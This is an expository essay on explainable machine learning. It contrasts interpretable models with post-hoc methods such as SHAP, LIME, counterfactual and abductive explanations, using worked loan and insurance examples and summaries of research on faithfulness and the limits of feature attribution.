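# The Model as Its Own Explanation, Compared with Other Forms of Explanation in Machine Learning

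## What does it mean to give a model as its own explanation?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes facts about a case as input and returns an output such as a price, a diagnosis or a credit score. People who build such models, audit them or are affected by their outputs often want to know why a model produced a particular output. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to answer that question in two main ways. Some use a model simple enough to read, and show people the model. Others use a model that nobody can read and produce a separate account of it after training, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most.

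Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", because a simple model represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. Deep neural networks, and ensembles that pool the outputs of many smaller models, also represent themselves perfectly, but people cannot understand them by looking at them. For those, Lundberg and Lee wrote, one needs a simpler "explanation model", which they defined as any interpretable approximation of the original. They made the point about simple models before turning to their main subject, SHAP, a method for explaining models that people cannot read.

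Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, express the same idea as an equation. If $f$ is the model and $E(f)$ is the information the user receives about it, then $E(f) = f$ for an interpretable model. With any other kind of explanation, $E(f)$ is a different object from $f$, and somebody has to check how well the two agree.

### Models that people can read

An interpretable model is one that a person with suitable knowledge can inspect and follow. Other names for it are glass-box, white-box, transparent and ante-hoc interpretable. Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, in its chapter *Methods Overview*, places the decision at the level of the learning algorithm, which has to restrict its search to models that people can interpret. Four families come up most often:

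- A linear score multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- A rule list is a series of if-then statements; the reader starts at the top and stops at the first one that applies.
- A decision tree is a branching set of questions with an output at the end of each branch.
- An additive model adds up one contribution per input, as a linear score does, but each contribution may follow a curve (rising for the first ten years of employment, say, and flat after that).

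Take a lender who scores applicants for a loan with the formula

$$\text{score} = 20 + 3 \times \text{years employed} - 5 \times \text{open loans}$$

and approves anyone who reaches 25. The average applicant has 6 years of employment and 2 open loans, and scores 28. One applicant has 6 years and 3 loans. Her score is 20 + 18 − 15 = 23, and the lender refuses her.

To give the model as the explanation is to hand her the formula and the threshold. The lender could also write the same decisions, for whole years and up to five loans, as a rule list:

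| If the applicant has this many open loans | approve from this many years employed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 |

A decision tree would split on the number of loans first and the years second. The applicant can quickly find her row and see that she is a year short. But the tree doesn't show her a score, so she can't see how close she came.

How far a person can follow a model depends on what "follow" means. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of transparency that earlier papers had tended to treat as one.

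A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan score easily meets this standard. Decision trees are harder to classify, as Lipton noticed, because even a large tree can take little work to use once. A balanced tree with about a thousand endings needs only ten yes-or-no questions per applicant, so the applicant could check her own refusal by hand and still not know how the tree treats anyone else.

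Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own. In the loan score, the −5 means five points off for every open loan. If the lender replaced "years employed" with an unnamed index computed from forty bank-account variables, the arithmetic would be as easy as before, but nobody could say what the weight of 3 meant. Lipton also warned against reading weights too confidently even when the inputs have plain names. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

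Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new datasets. Deep networks have no such guarantee. The guarantee doesn't help the refused applicant, but it matters to a lender who refits the score automatically every month.

Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, tried to turn this into a test. They treat an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose, and they require a complete one to include verified statements of what each part does and how the parts combine. A regression with five variables passes, because a person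 can understand "these five factors add up". In a regression with 10,000 variables, each coefficient is just as easy to state and "these 10,000 factors add up" is just as true, but that statement doesn't help the reader understand the model. Such a model might still pass if its variables fell into meaningful groups, such as lab values and medications, that one could explain group by group. Variables generated by an automated procedure may have no such grouping.

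Merry and colleagues' worked example is PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They wrote a statement for each predictor, grouped the predictors into four clinical clusters and added one statement for the whole model. They checked the result themselves against the original publications and wrote it for academics who know predictive models. The example is therefore decent evidence that someone can explain a model of that size completely, but much weaker evidence that a doctor or a patient could use the explanation.

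### Accounts produced after training

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model, produced by a separate procedure. It comes in several forms, and the lender could send the refused applicant any of them.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players, with the features as the players and the prediction as the payout. One starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

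For the refused applicant the starting point is 28. If her 3 loans come first, the expected score drops to 23, and her 6 years of employment, which are exactly average, then leave it there. If the 6 years come first, the expected score stays at 28 until the loans bring it down to 23. Employment gets 0 and loans get −5 in both orders. When the model is linear and the features are statistically independent, there is a shortcut:

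$$\phi_j = w_j \,(x_j - \mathrm{E}[x_j])$$

The attribution $\phi_j$ of feature $j$ is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. That gives 3 × (6 − 6) = 0 for employment and −5 × (3 − 2) = −5 for loans.

SHAP values obey a sum rule, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the base value plus all the attributions must equal the model's output. Their paper contains a slip here that can trip up anyone who tries the formula on paper. Its Corollary 1, on linear models, prints the intercept as the base value. In the example that would be 20, and 20 + 0 − 5 is 15, when the applicant's score is 23. The right base value is the average prediction, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, derive:

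$$\phi_0 = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j \,\mathrm{E}[x_j]$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the intercept and the $\beta_j$ are the weights. The base value is 20 + 3 × 6 − 5 × 2 = 28, and adding the contributions of 0 and −5 gives the prediction, 23. Lundberg and Lee's general definition also starts from the expected prediction, so the corollary conflicts with the rest of their paper. The intercept is the correct base value only when the weighted averages sum to zero, for instance when an analyst has first subtracted each feature's mean from its values.

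The independence condition also matters, and was the main concern of Aas and colleagues. Suppose that people with 3 open loans have been employed for 7 years on average, because both numbers tend to rise with age, while people employed for 6 years still have 2 loans on average. Revealing the 3 loans first now lowers the expected score only from 28 to 26, and revealing the 6 years then lowers it by another 3 points. Averaged over both orders, loans get −3.5 and employment −1.5, although the formula, the applicant and the averages are the same as before. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of the method, treats features as independent and would still return −5 and 0.

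A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate another, either on all inputs or near one input. LIME builds a local surrogate by sampling inputs around the case in question, giving more weight to the closer ones, and fitting a small linear model to the original model's outputs. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions, so LIME is both a surrogate method and an attribution method. In the lender example, a surrogate might be the rule "approve anyone with two open loans or fewer". This rule matches every decision for applicants with 5 or 6 years of employment, but it would reject someone with 7 years and 3 loans, who scores 26 and gets the loan.

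A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. With one more year of employment, the applicant would have scored 26, and the lender would have approved her. With one fewer loan, she would have scored 28. Both statements are true, so whoever writes the letter has to choose one or include both.

An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any value were removed. Three open loans alone do not guarantee a refusal, since an applicant with 7 years of employment would still get the loan. Six years of employment alone do not guarantee one either, since most people with 6 years get the loan. The only abductive explanation of this refusal therefore contains both values, including the 6 years of employment, to which SHAP assigned zero.

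The lender might also explain by example, pointing to a similar past applicant, perhaps one with 5 years and 3 loans who scored 20 and was also refused. For a neural network, Lipton describes finding the cases that are nearest in the network's internal representation, and he compares this to doctors citing case studies. An explanation can also be written in ordinary prose. Lipton's example is a second model trained to describe a first model's choices by imitating how human players had explained their own. He cautions that its descriptions may be plausible without being accurate.

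### Judging an explanation

One more year of employment would have got the applicant the loan, though she could easily take the zero for employment to mean that her employment is beside the point. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, from whom she does not differ in employment, while the counterfactual compares her with a different version of herself. Anyone who has the formula and the averages can work out both, as well as the abductive explanation. But nobody can recover the effect of another year from the SHAP values for this case, because an attribution of 0 with 6 years against an average of 6 is compatible with a weight of 3, 300 or −3. A reader of the formula still has to derive these explanations, and *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for explainable AI methods, makes the related point that even with an intrinsically interpretable model someone has to communicate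 the relevant result.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. A model's own formula is trivially faithful because it is what the model computes. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls such explanations "lossless" and treats LIME and SHAP as approximations that can be unreliable or misleading. This weakness is central to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation in high-stakes decisions. What counts as faithful is not fully settled. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes testing whether seeing an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs.

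The SHAP values for the loan only partly pass that test. An observer who reads "employment 0, loans −5" will probably guess, correctly, that one loan fewer would raise the score to 28. The same observer will probably guess that one more year of employment would leave it at 23, when it would in fact be 26. Every number in the attribution is correct by SHAP's definition, but the attribution still misleads on the question the applicant is most likely to ask. People read attributions as forecasts, although they are comparisons with the average. A definition of faithfulness that ignores this would be of little help to them, even if the mistake is arguably theirs.

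Usability, or what people can do with an explanation, is a separate matter. A loan applicant can use the counterfactual to see what to change, but it is almost no help to an auditor who needs the weights to check whether the lender penalises open loans too heavily. Subhash and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a loan applicant and a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, since she may act on every item. The scientist has time for a long list and can use expert knowledge to remove false entries, so would rather not miss anything.

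The formula and SHAP also divide the work differently. With the formula, the lender did most of the work before the first applicant arrived, by finding a score short enough to read that still predicts repayment. The applicant also has to do a sum. SHAP requires less work from the reader and more computation. An exact calculation runs over all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten features, beyond which one has to approximate. The lender may also lose accuracy by choosing a readable formula, if some unreadable model would have predicted repayment better. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) attributes the prevailing preference for post-hoc methods to the assumption that this loss is inevitable.

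### When the model is too large to read

In the loan example, the faithful explanation is also short. If the lender's model used 10,000 features, the full formula would still be perfectly faithful, but it would be too long to be of any use to the applicant. A letter listing only the ten largest terms would be readable, but it would omit 9,990 terms whose sum might have decided her case. Subhash and colleagues describe this as a tension between faithfulness and complexity, where complexity is the mental effort an explanation requires of its user.

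Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the tension mathematically. He measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity) and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If a simpler explanation agreed with the model on every input, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the assumption. A perfect explanation can therefore never be simpler than the model. In this sense, Lundberg and Lee's sentence also holds for complicated models, except that nobody can read the best explanation.

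The theorem has three limitations. It guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input, which may never occur in practice. It also concerns the shortest program that computes what the model computes, which may be far shorter than the model as its developers stored it. A network with a million weights might have learned a function equivalent to the loan formula, and the formula would then be a tiny, perfect explanation. Program length is also only a rough measure of the effort a person needs to understand a program, since a short one can be very hard to follow.

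Rao's results on smooth functions also help explain why large models are hard to simplify. One way to approximate such a function is to divide the input space into small cells and list one output per cell. With ten steps along each feature, the list has 100 entries for two features and $10^{20}$ for twenty. This is an upper bound from one crude method, and a function with some structure, such as a linear score, does not need nearly so long a list.

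One way to ease the tension is to explain the model only in some region of the inputs. Rao also shows that such a local explanation can be much simpler than one that has to hold everywhere. For example, the two-loan rule is simpler than the formula and matches its decisions exactly for people with 5 or 6 years of employment. But the rule may stop matching the formula if the applicants change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a version of this. Suppose a model and a simplified explanation do about equally well on the usual cases, within a margin $\varepsilon_0$, but the explanation does worse than the model by $\delta$ in some rare region. If the share of cases from that region rises to $(\Delta + \varepsilon_0)/\delta$, the explanation does worse overall by at least $\Delta$, while the model does as well as it did before.

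For the lender, the rare region could be recent graduates. Someone with 1 year of employment and 1 open loan scores 18, well short of approval, but she would be approved under the two-loan rule. If many graduates start to apply, the rule will fail repeatedly even though the formula hasn't changed. Anyone who relies on a local explanation therefore needs to know where it stops being valid, and a list of LIME or SHAP values doesn't usually include that information.

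## How faithful are explanations produced after training?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known argument that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, which requires no experiment. If a separate explanation matched the model on every input, nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model on some inputs, as Rao later proved. A user who can't tell which inputs those are has no good reason to trust the explanation in any particular case, or the model it explains. Rudin concluded that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

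Her own example is an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time and so is wrong 10% of the time. How bad that is depends on which decisions are wrong. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate model agrees with it 95% of the time. The surrogate gets 50 decisions wrong. If all 50 are applicants the lender refused, the surrogate approves half of the refused applicants, who are the people most likely to ask for an explanation. Agreement of 90% would not show that a surrogate is faithful here, because a surrogate that approves everyone achieves it.

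Anyone who can run both models can easily catch some of these errors by checking whether the models agree on the applicant in question, and can discard the surrogate if they don't. But the two models can give the same output for different reasons, which was Rudin's other objection. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the datasets she had worked with. A surrogate could therefore imitate such a model quite well with a rule about race, even if the model never used race.

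Rudin thought that this had happened to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race had an effect even after they accounted for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear stand-in could easily have attributed a nonlinear effect of age to race. Rudin could not prove that COMPAS ignores race, since the formula is secret. She suggested that people call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

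### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

LIME and SHAP both involve choices that can change the explanation, even for a very small model. Suppose an insurer scores a driver's risk from age alone. The score falls by one point a year until it reaches 0 at age 50, then rises by three points a year. A 20-year-old scores 30, a 45-year-old scores 5 and a 70-year-old scores 60.

To fit its local surrogate, LIME chooses the linear model $g$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, usually with a penalty for using many features:

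$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ is the case, the $z$ are the inputs that LIME samples around $x$, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight on each $z$, which shrinks with distance from $x$.

For the 45-year-old driver, suppose LIME samples the ages 40, 45 and 50. The scores are 10, 5 and 0, and the line through them falls by one point a year. If it samples 20, 45 and 70 instead, the scores are 30, 5 and 60, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.6 points a year. The driver would learn from the first explanation that getting older lowers her risk score and from the second that it raises it, although only the width of the neighbourhood has changed. A careful analyst would notice that the second line fits badly (it accounts for about 30% of the variation in the scores), but would still have to decide how narrow the neighbourhood should be.

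The SHAP value of feature $j$, an average over all orders of revealing the features, is also a weighted sum over subsets of the other features:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$M$ is the number of features and $v(S)$ is the expected output given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $j$. With three features, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair. Kernel SHAP samples subsets when there are too many to list. It fills in the absent features with values from a set of background cases, runs the model on the resulting inputs, and recovers the attributions with a weighted regression.

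With a single feature, the formula reduces to the case's output minus the average output for the background. If the insurer uses 50-year-olds as the background, the 45-year-old gets an attribution of 5 − 0 = +5 for her age. If it uses 70-year-olds, she gets 5 − 60 = −55. Both numbers are right, since each compares her with a different group, but no one can interpret either number without knowing the background.

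Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these choices and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Besides the baseline and the neighbourhood, researchers have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. They can fill it in independently of the known features, or with values typical given those features. The two methods agree only if the features are independent, which is why the refused loan applicant's attributions shifted once employment and loans were correlated. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report these settings along with the attributions, and propose a ten-item checklist.

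Even the way a program stores a feature can change the explanation of a prediction. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then froze the model and explained its outputs for 120 people, first with their exact ages and then with each age replaced by the midpoint of an age band, using six different sets of bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people under any set. Depending on the bands, however, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class but got a SHAP value for age that had moved by more than random sampling would normally move it.

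LIME's value for age changed by more than its own noise in only two of the six conditions, but LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel reran it. The order of the features hardly changed under either method, which is reassuring for people who read only the ranking. Patel's study covers one dataset, one model and one feature.

I don't think SHAP was at fault here. In one condition, the model received 67 as the age of everyone between 44 and 90, and the SHAP value correctly described what the model did with that number. But a 44-year-old reading the explanation wouldn't know that it was based on an age of 67.

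### Measuring faithfulness

The simplest measure is fidelity, the share of inputs on which a surrogate and the model give the same output. It doesn't work for explanations that make no predictions of their own. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, proposed two quantities that cover more kinds of explanation. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another input gets the same prediction if the explanation is true of it, whether or not the method gave it that explanation. If $e(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$, then

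$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\big)$$

$$m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

where $x'$ is a random input of the kind that occurs in practice.

Dasgupta and colleagues' running example is a program that labels photographs by habitat and gives explanations such as "contains a zebra". Suppose ten photographs get that explanation, and the program labels nine of them savannah and one grassland. The consistency is 0.9 for each savannah photograph and 0.1 for the grassland photograph, or 0.82 on average. Suppose ten more photographs also contain a zebra, but the program explains them with "contains a river" and labels them wetland. Of the 20 photographs with a zebra, only nine have the label savannah, so the sufficiency of "contains a zebra" for a savannah photograph is 0.45. Both quantities depend on which inputs the program receives. They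 remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

Unlike LIME, SHAP has perfect consistency, because its sum rule means that two inputs with identical attributions must have identical outputs. This is limited evidence in SHAP's favour, since few inputs share exactly the same SHAP values, and a method that gave every input its own serial number as an explanation would also be perfectly consistent. Sufficiency would be more informative, but Dasgupta and colleagues did not assess it for either method because it is unclear which other inputs a LIME or SHAP explanation applies to.

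Another approach is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model, and see how much accuracy it loses. In ROAR, a 2019 benchmark that does this, many popular methods did no better than random rankings, according to a summary in *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations. However, the retrained model is not the one that the explanation described. If it can get the same information from a correlated feature, accuracy will hardly fall, even when the original model relied heavily on the deleted one.

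*XAI-Units* (2025) tests attribution methods on handcrafted models, whose inner workings are known in advance, so the attributions can be compared with a correct answer. A method that passes on a handcrafted model may still fail on a trained one, and for most models in use, no correct answer is available. How well LIME's linear model fits its own samples is a poor substitute, since Patel found that the fit stayed almost constant while the attributions changed.

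### High agreement with the model can still mislead

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) tested whether a high-fidelity explanation could persuade people to trust a model that they would reject if they saw the model itself. The researchers asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant on bail would flee or reoffend. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote it as a short, readable set of if-then rules and fitted three explanations to its outputs.

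In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Share who would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
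| Explanation with only the two wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, and 9.1% is probably one person out of eleven, so the percentages are imprecise. Still, a gap between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The students had some knowledge of bail decisions, but judges might have been more suspicious.

The misleading explanations worked because other features in the data carry information about race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. If two features always have the same value, a rule about one gives the same outputs as a rule about the other, so comparing outputs on realistic inputs can't distinguish the rules. Distinguishing them requires changing one feature without the other and running the model again.

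Kernel SHAP does roughly this when it fills in absent features independently. The version that respects correlations can give a large attribution to a feature that the model ignores. However, independent filling produces unrealistic inputs, such as a retired 19-year-old. Patel cites earlier work that exploited such inputs to make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Someone who audits a model with either method therefore needs some assurance that the model's owner hasn't designed it to mislead the audit.

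The bail study is good evidence for showing people the model, but it also counts slightly against doing so. The explanation that persuaded 88% of the students was a readable set of rules. If a court had used those rules as its model, the students would presumably have approved of it, even though it would have given the same answer as the model they rejected in 98.2% of the test cases. Seeing the model protects people from false beliefs about which features it uses, but it doesn't reveal that a permitted feature is standing in for race.

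### When methods disagree

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict, for instance about which features were most important or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

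The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly). For a neural network trained on data about COMPAS scores, with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same position in both rankings for most pairs. For images, LIME's and Kernel SHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while the rankings from two of the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

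Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused loan applicant, a gradient method would give employment a value of 3 and SHAP would give it 0, and both would be right, because the gradient measures a rate of change and SHAP a comparison with the average. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two such methods is correct. That seems right when the methods answer different questions, but it does not excuse a method that gives different results when someone runs it twice. The argument also does not help the practitioners much. All but one of the data scientists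 knew that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, yet most still treated a different set of top features as a contradiction.

Agreement between attribution methods is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy a standard set of axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Two methods may therefore agree because they share assumptions, even if those assumptions don't suit the user's question.

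Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different kinds of models that make the same predictions and examines why their attributions still disagree. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a related result about models trained on strongly correlated features. Suppose two equally good models rank income and debt-to-income ratio in opposite orders. A ranking that places every feature above or below every other can't be both faithful to each model and the same for both, because a faithful ranking has to change when the model's order does.

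In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had feature rankings that were unstable when the model was retrained with a different random seed. The survey comes from a preprint by independent researchers. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This rules out gaps in the logic but can't show that the assumptions fit real training, though the core result assumes very little. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when features can't be separated. The averages give a more accurate picture of the data, but an applicant refused by a particular model wants an explanation of that model.

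The ranking changes because the model has changed, and a faithful explanation should change with it. Interpretable models have the same instability, so it is not an argument against post-hoc explanation in particular. Lasso, a common way to fit short linear formulas, can put all the weight on one of two correlated features and drop the other, and a slightly different sample might reverse the choice.

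### What an attribution cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone can tell from an attribution how the model would respond to a change in one feature. They considered methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method obeys the same sum rule as SHAP, with the average output for the baseline as the base value. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" differently, to mean that a method ranks all features.) When a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were explained alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline input to the case.

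These properties cause trouble in the insurer's example. With a 70-year-old as the baseline, completeness fixes the attribution for the 45-year-old at 5 − 60 = −55. A second model that also gives 5 at age 45 and 60 at age 70 would get the same attribution, even if its score, unlike the insurer's, rose with age around 45. The attribution depends only on the scores at those two ages, so the driver can't use it to tell whether her score is about to rise or fall.

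The general proof works in the same way. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution one likes, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by adjusting its output further away. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the case can therefore have the same attribution. They state the result in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls". Let specificity be the test's worst-case chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

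$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, so no test based on such an attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend between the case and the baseline, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so attributions might be more reliable for the models that training actually produces. To check, the researchers trained ten small neural networks on each of eight datasets and tried to infer two things from attributions: whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to chance.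 The networks were simple even by 2022 standards, but I see no reason why larger ones would make the inference easier.

A Shapley value near zero does not in general mean that a feature has no effect, but people do make this inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

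The theorem limits what one can conclude from SHAP values about the model's behaviour near a case, but later papers have misreported it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker and colleagues describe it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, although SHAP satisfies both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. Suppose one wants to know whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Although this post-hoc method offers a guarantee, it isn't a general solution because the number of runs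 grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Post-hoc explanations that are true of the model

Counterfactual explanations also come from running the model. Dasgupta and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Producing one requires running the model on the changed input, so it is true that the change would have altered the output, however complicated the model is.

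Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong concerns explanations that stand in for the model on every input, so it doesn't apply to a counterfactual, which makes a claim about only two inputs. That claim can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. The same goes for an abductive explanation if someone has proved its guarantee rather than estimated it from samples. The claim that a counterfactual is the *nearest* one is harder to establish, because it means that no closer input gets a different output, and it also depends on how one measures distance.

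SHAP is an intermediate case. Exact SHAP values are true statements about averages, and errors arise only when someone estimates them badly or reads them as forecasts. LIME's coefficients and other surrogates only approximate the model, so Rudin's argument applies to them directly.

Every post-hoc explanation, even a true one, is open to the criticism that somebody chose what to include. If a lender's model uses race, the lender could truthfully tell each refused applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, and never mention race. The applicants would be misled much as the law students were. Rudin made a similar point about images. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, and in her example the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were almost the same for one photograph of a dog. Even an accurate map leaves out what the network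 did with the highlighted parts. A lender who publishes a short model in full cannot choose which parts to disclose.

### Explanations as idealisations

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argues that this doesn't disqualify them, at least in science. Scientists routinely learn from models they know to be partly false. Under the standard Oh calls "bounded factivity", an explanation may simplify as long as its users know its limits and test what it suggests. In reply to Rudin's objection, Oh argues that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world, so anyone who accepts one has already accepted that an imperfect copy can be useful.

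Oh's main example is a study of pancreas tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained neural networks to tell the two groups apart and used attribution methods to see what the networks relied on. The best network relied more on two lesser-known cell types and on nerve structures than on the insulin-producing cells that most theories emphasise. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after they adjusted for age, sex and body mass.

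This use of post-hoc explanation is convincing, but only because it hardly mattered whether the explanation was faithful. The attributions suggested where to look, and the evidence came from measuring the tissue. The measured distance to the fat cells would have been the same even if the attributions had misrepresented the network. A refused loan applicant has no comparable measurement to rely on. She wants to know about the model itself, so an explanation that is wrong about the model doesn't give her what she needs.

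The comparison with interpretable models also leaves out a second source of error. Any model can be wrong about the world, but a separate explanation of a black box can also misrepresent the black box. Physicists can usually say when an idealisation such as a frictionless surface will break down, whereas someone with a list of LIME coefficients normally can't say when the explanation will. Oh's defence requires knowing those limits, but Oh concedes that the paper offers no measurable criterion for when an explanation meets this requirement.

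## Does seeing an interpretable model tell you why it made a decision?

Even when a lender publishes a short model in full, a refused applicant still has to work out from it why she was refused. If the model is a decision tree, she could give the tests along the path that fits her case as the reason. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, argued that such a path is often a poor reason, because some of the tests on it make no difference to the answer.

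One of their examples is a published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses the defendant's age, number of prior offences, and whether he committed crimes as a juvenile. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the tree tests all three features and predicts a new offence. But being 25 or younger with two or three prior offences is enough for that prediction, with or without juvenile crimes. A defendant who took the whole path through the tree as the reason might wrongly conclude that his clean juvenile record had counted against him.

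### What an abductive explanation guarantees

Izza and colleagues would give the defendant an abductive explanation instead of the path. Formally, let $f$ be the model, $v$ the case, and $X$ a set of features. Fixing the features in $X$ at their values in $v$ guarantees the answer if

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

where $x$ ranges over every possible combination of feature values. $X$ is an abductive explanation if it meets this condition and no smaller set inside it does. Checking this takes less work than one might expect. Adding features to a guarantee never breaks it, so if removing any single feature breaks the guarantee, removing several must break it too. One only has to try as many removals as there are features in $X$.

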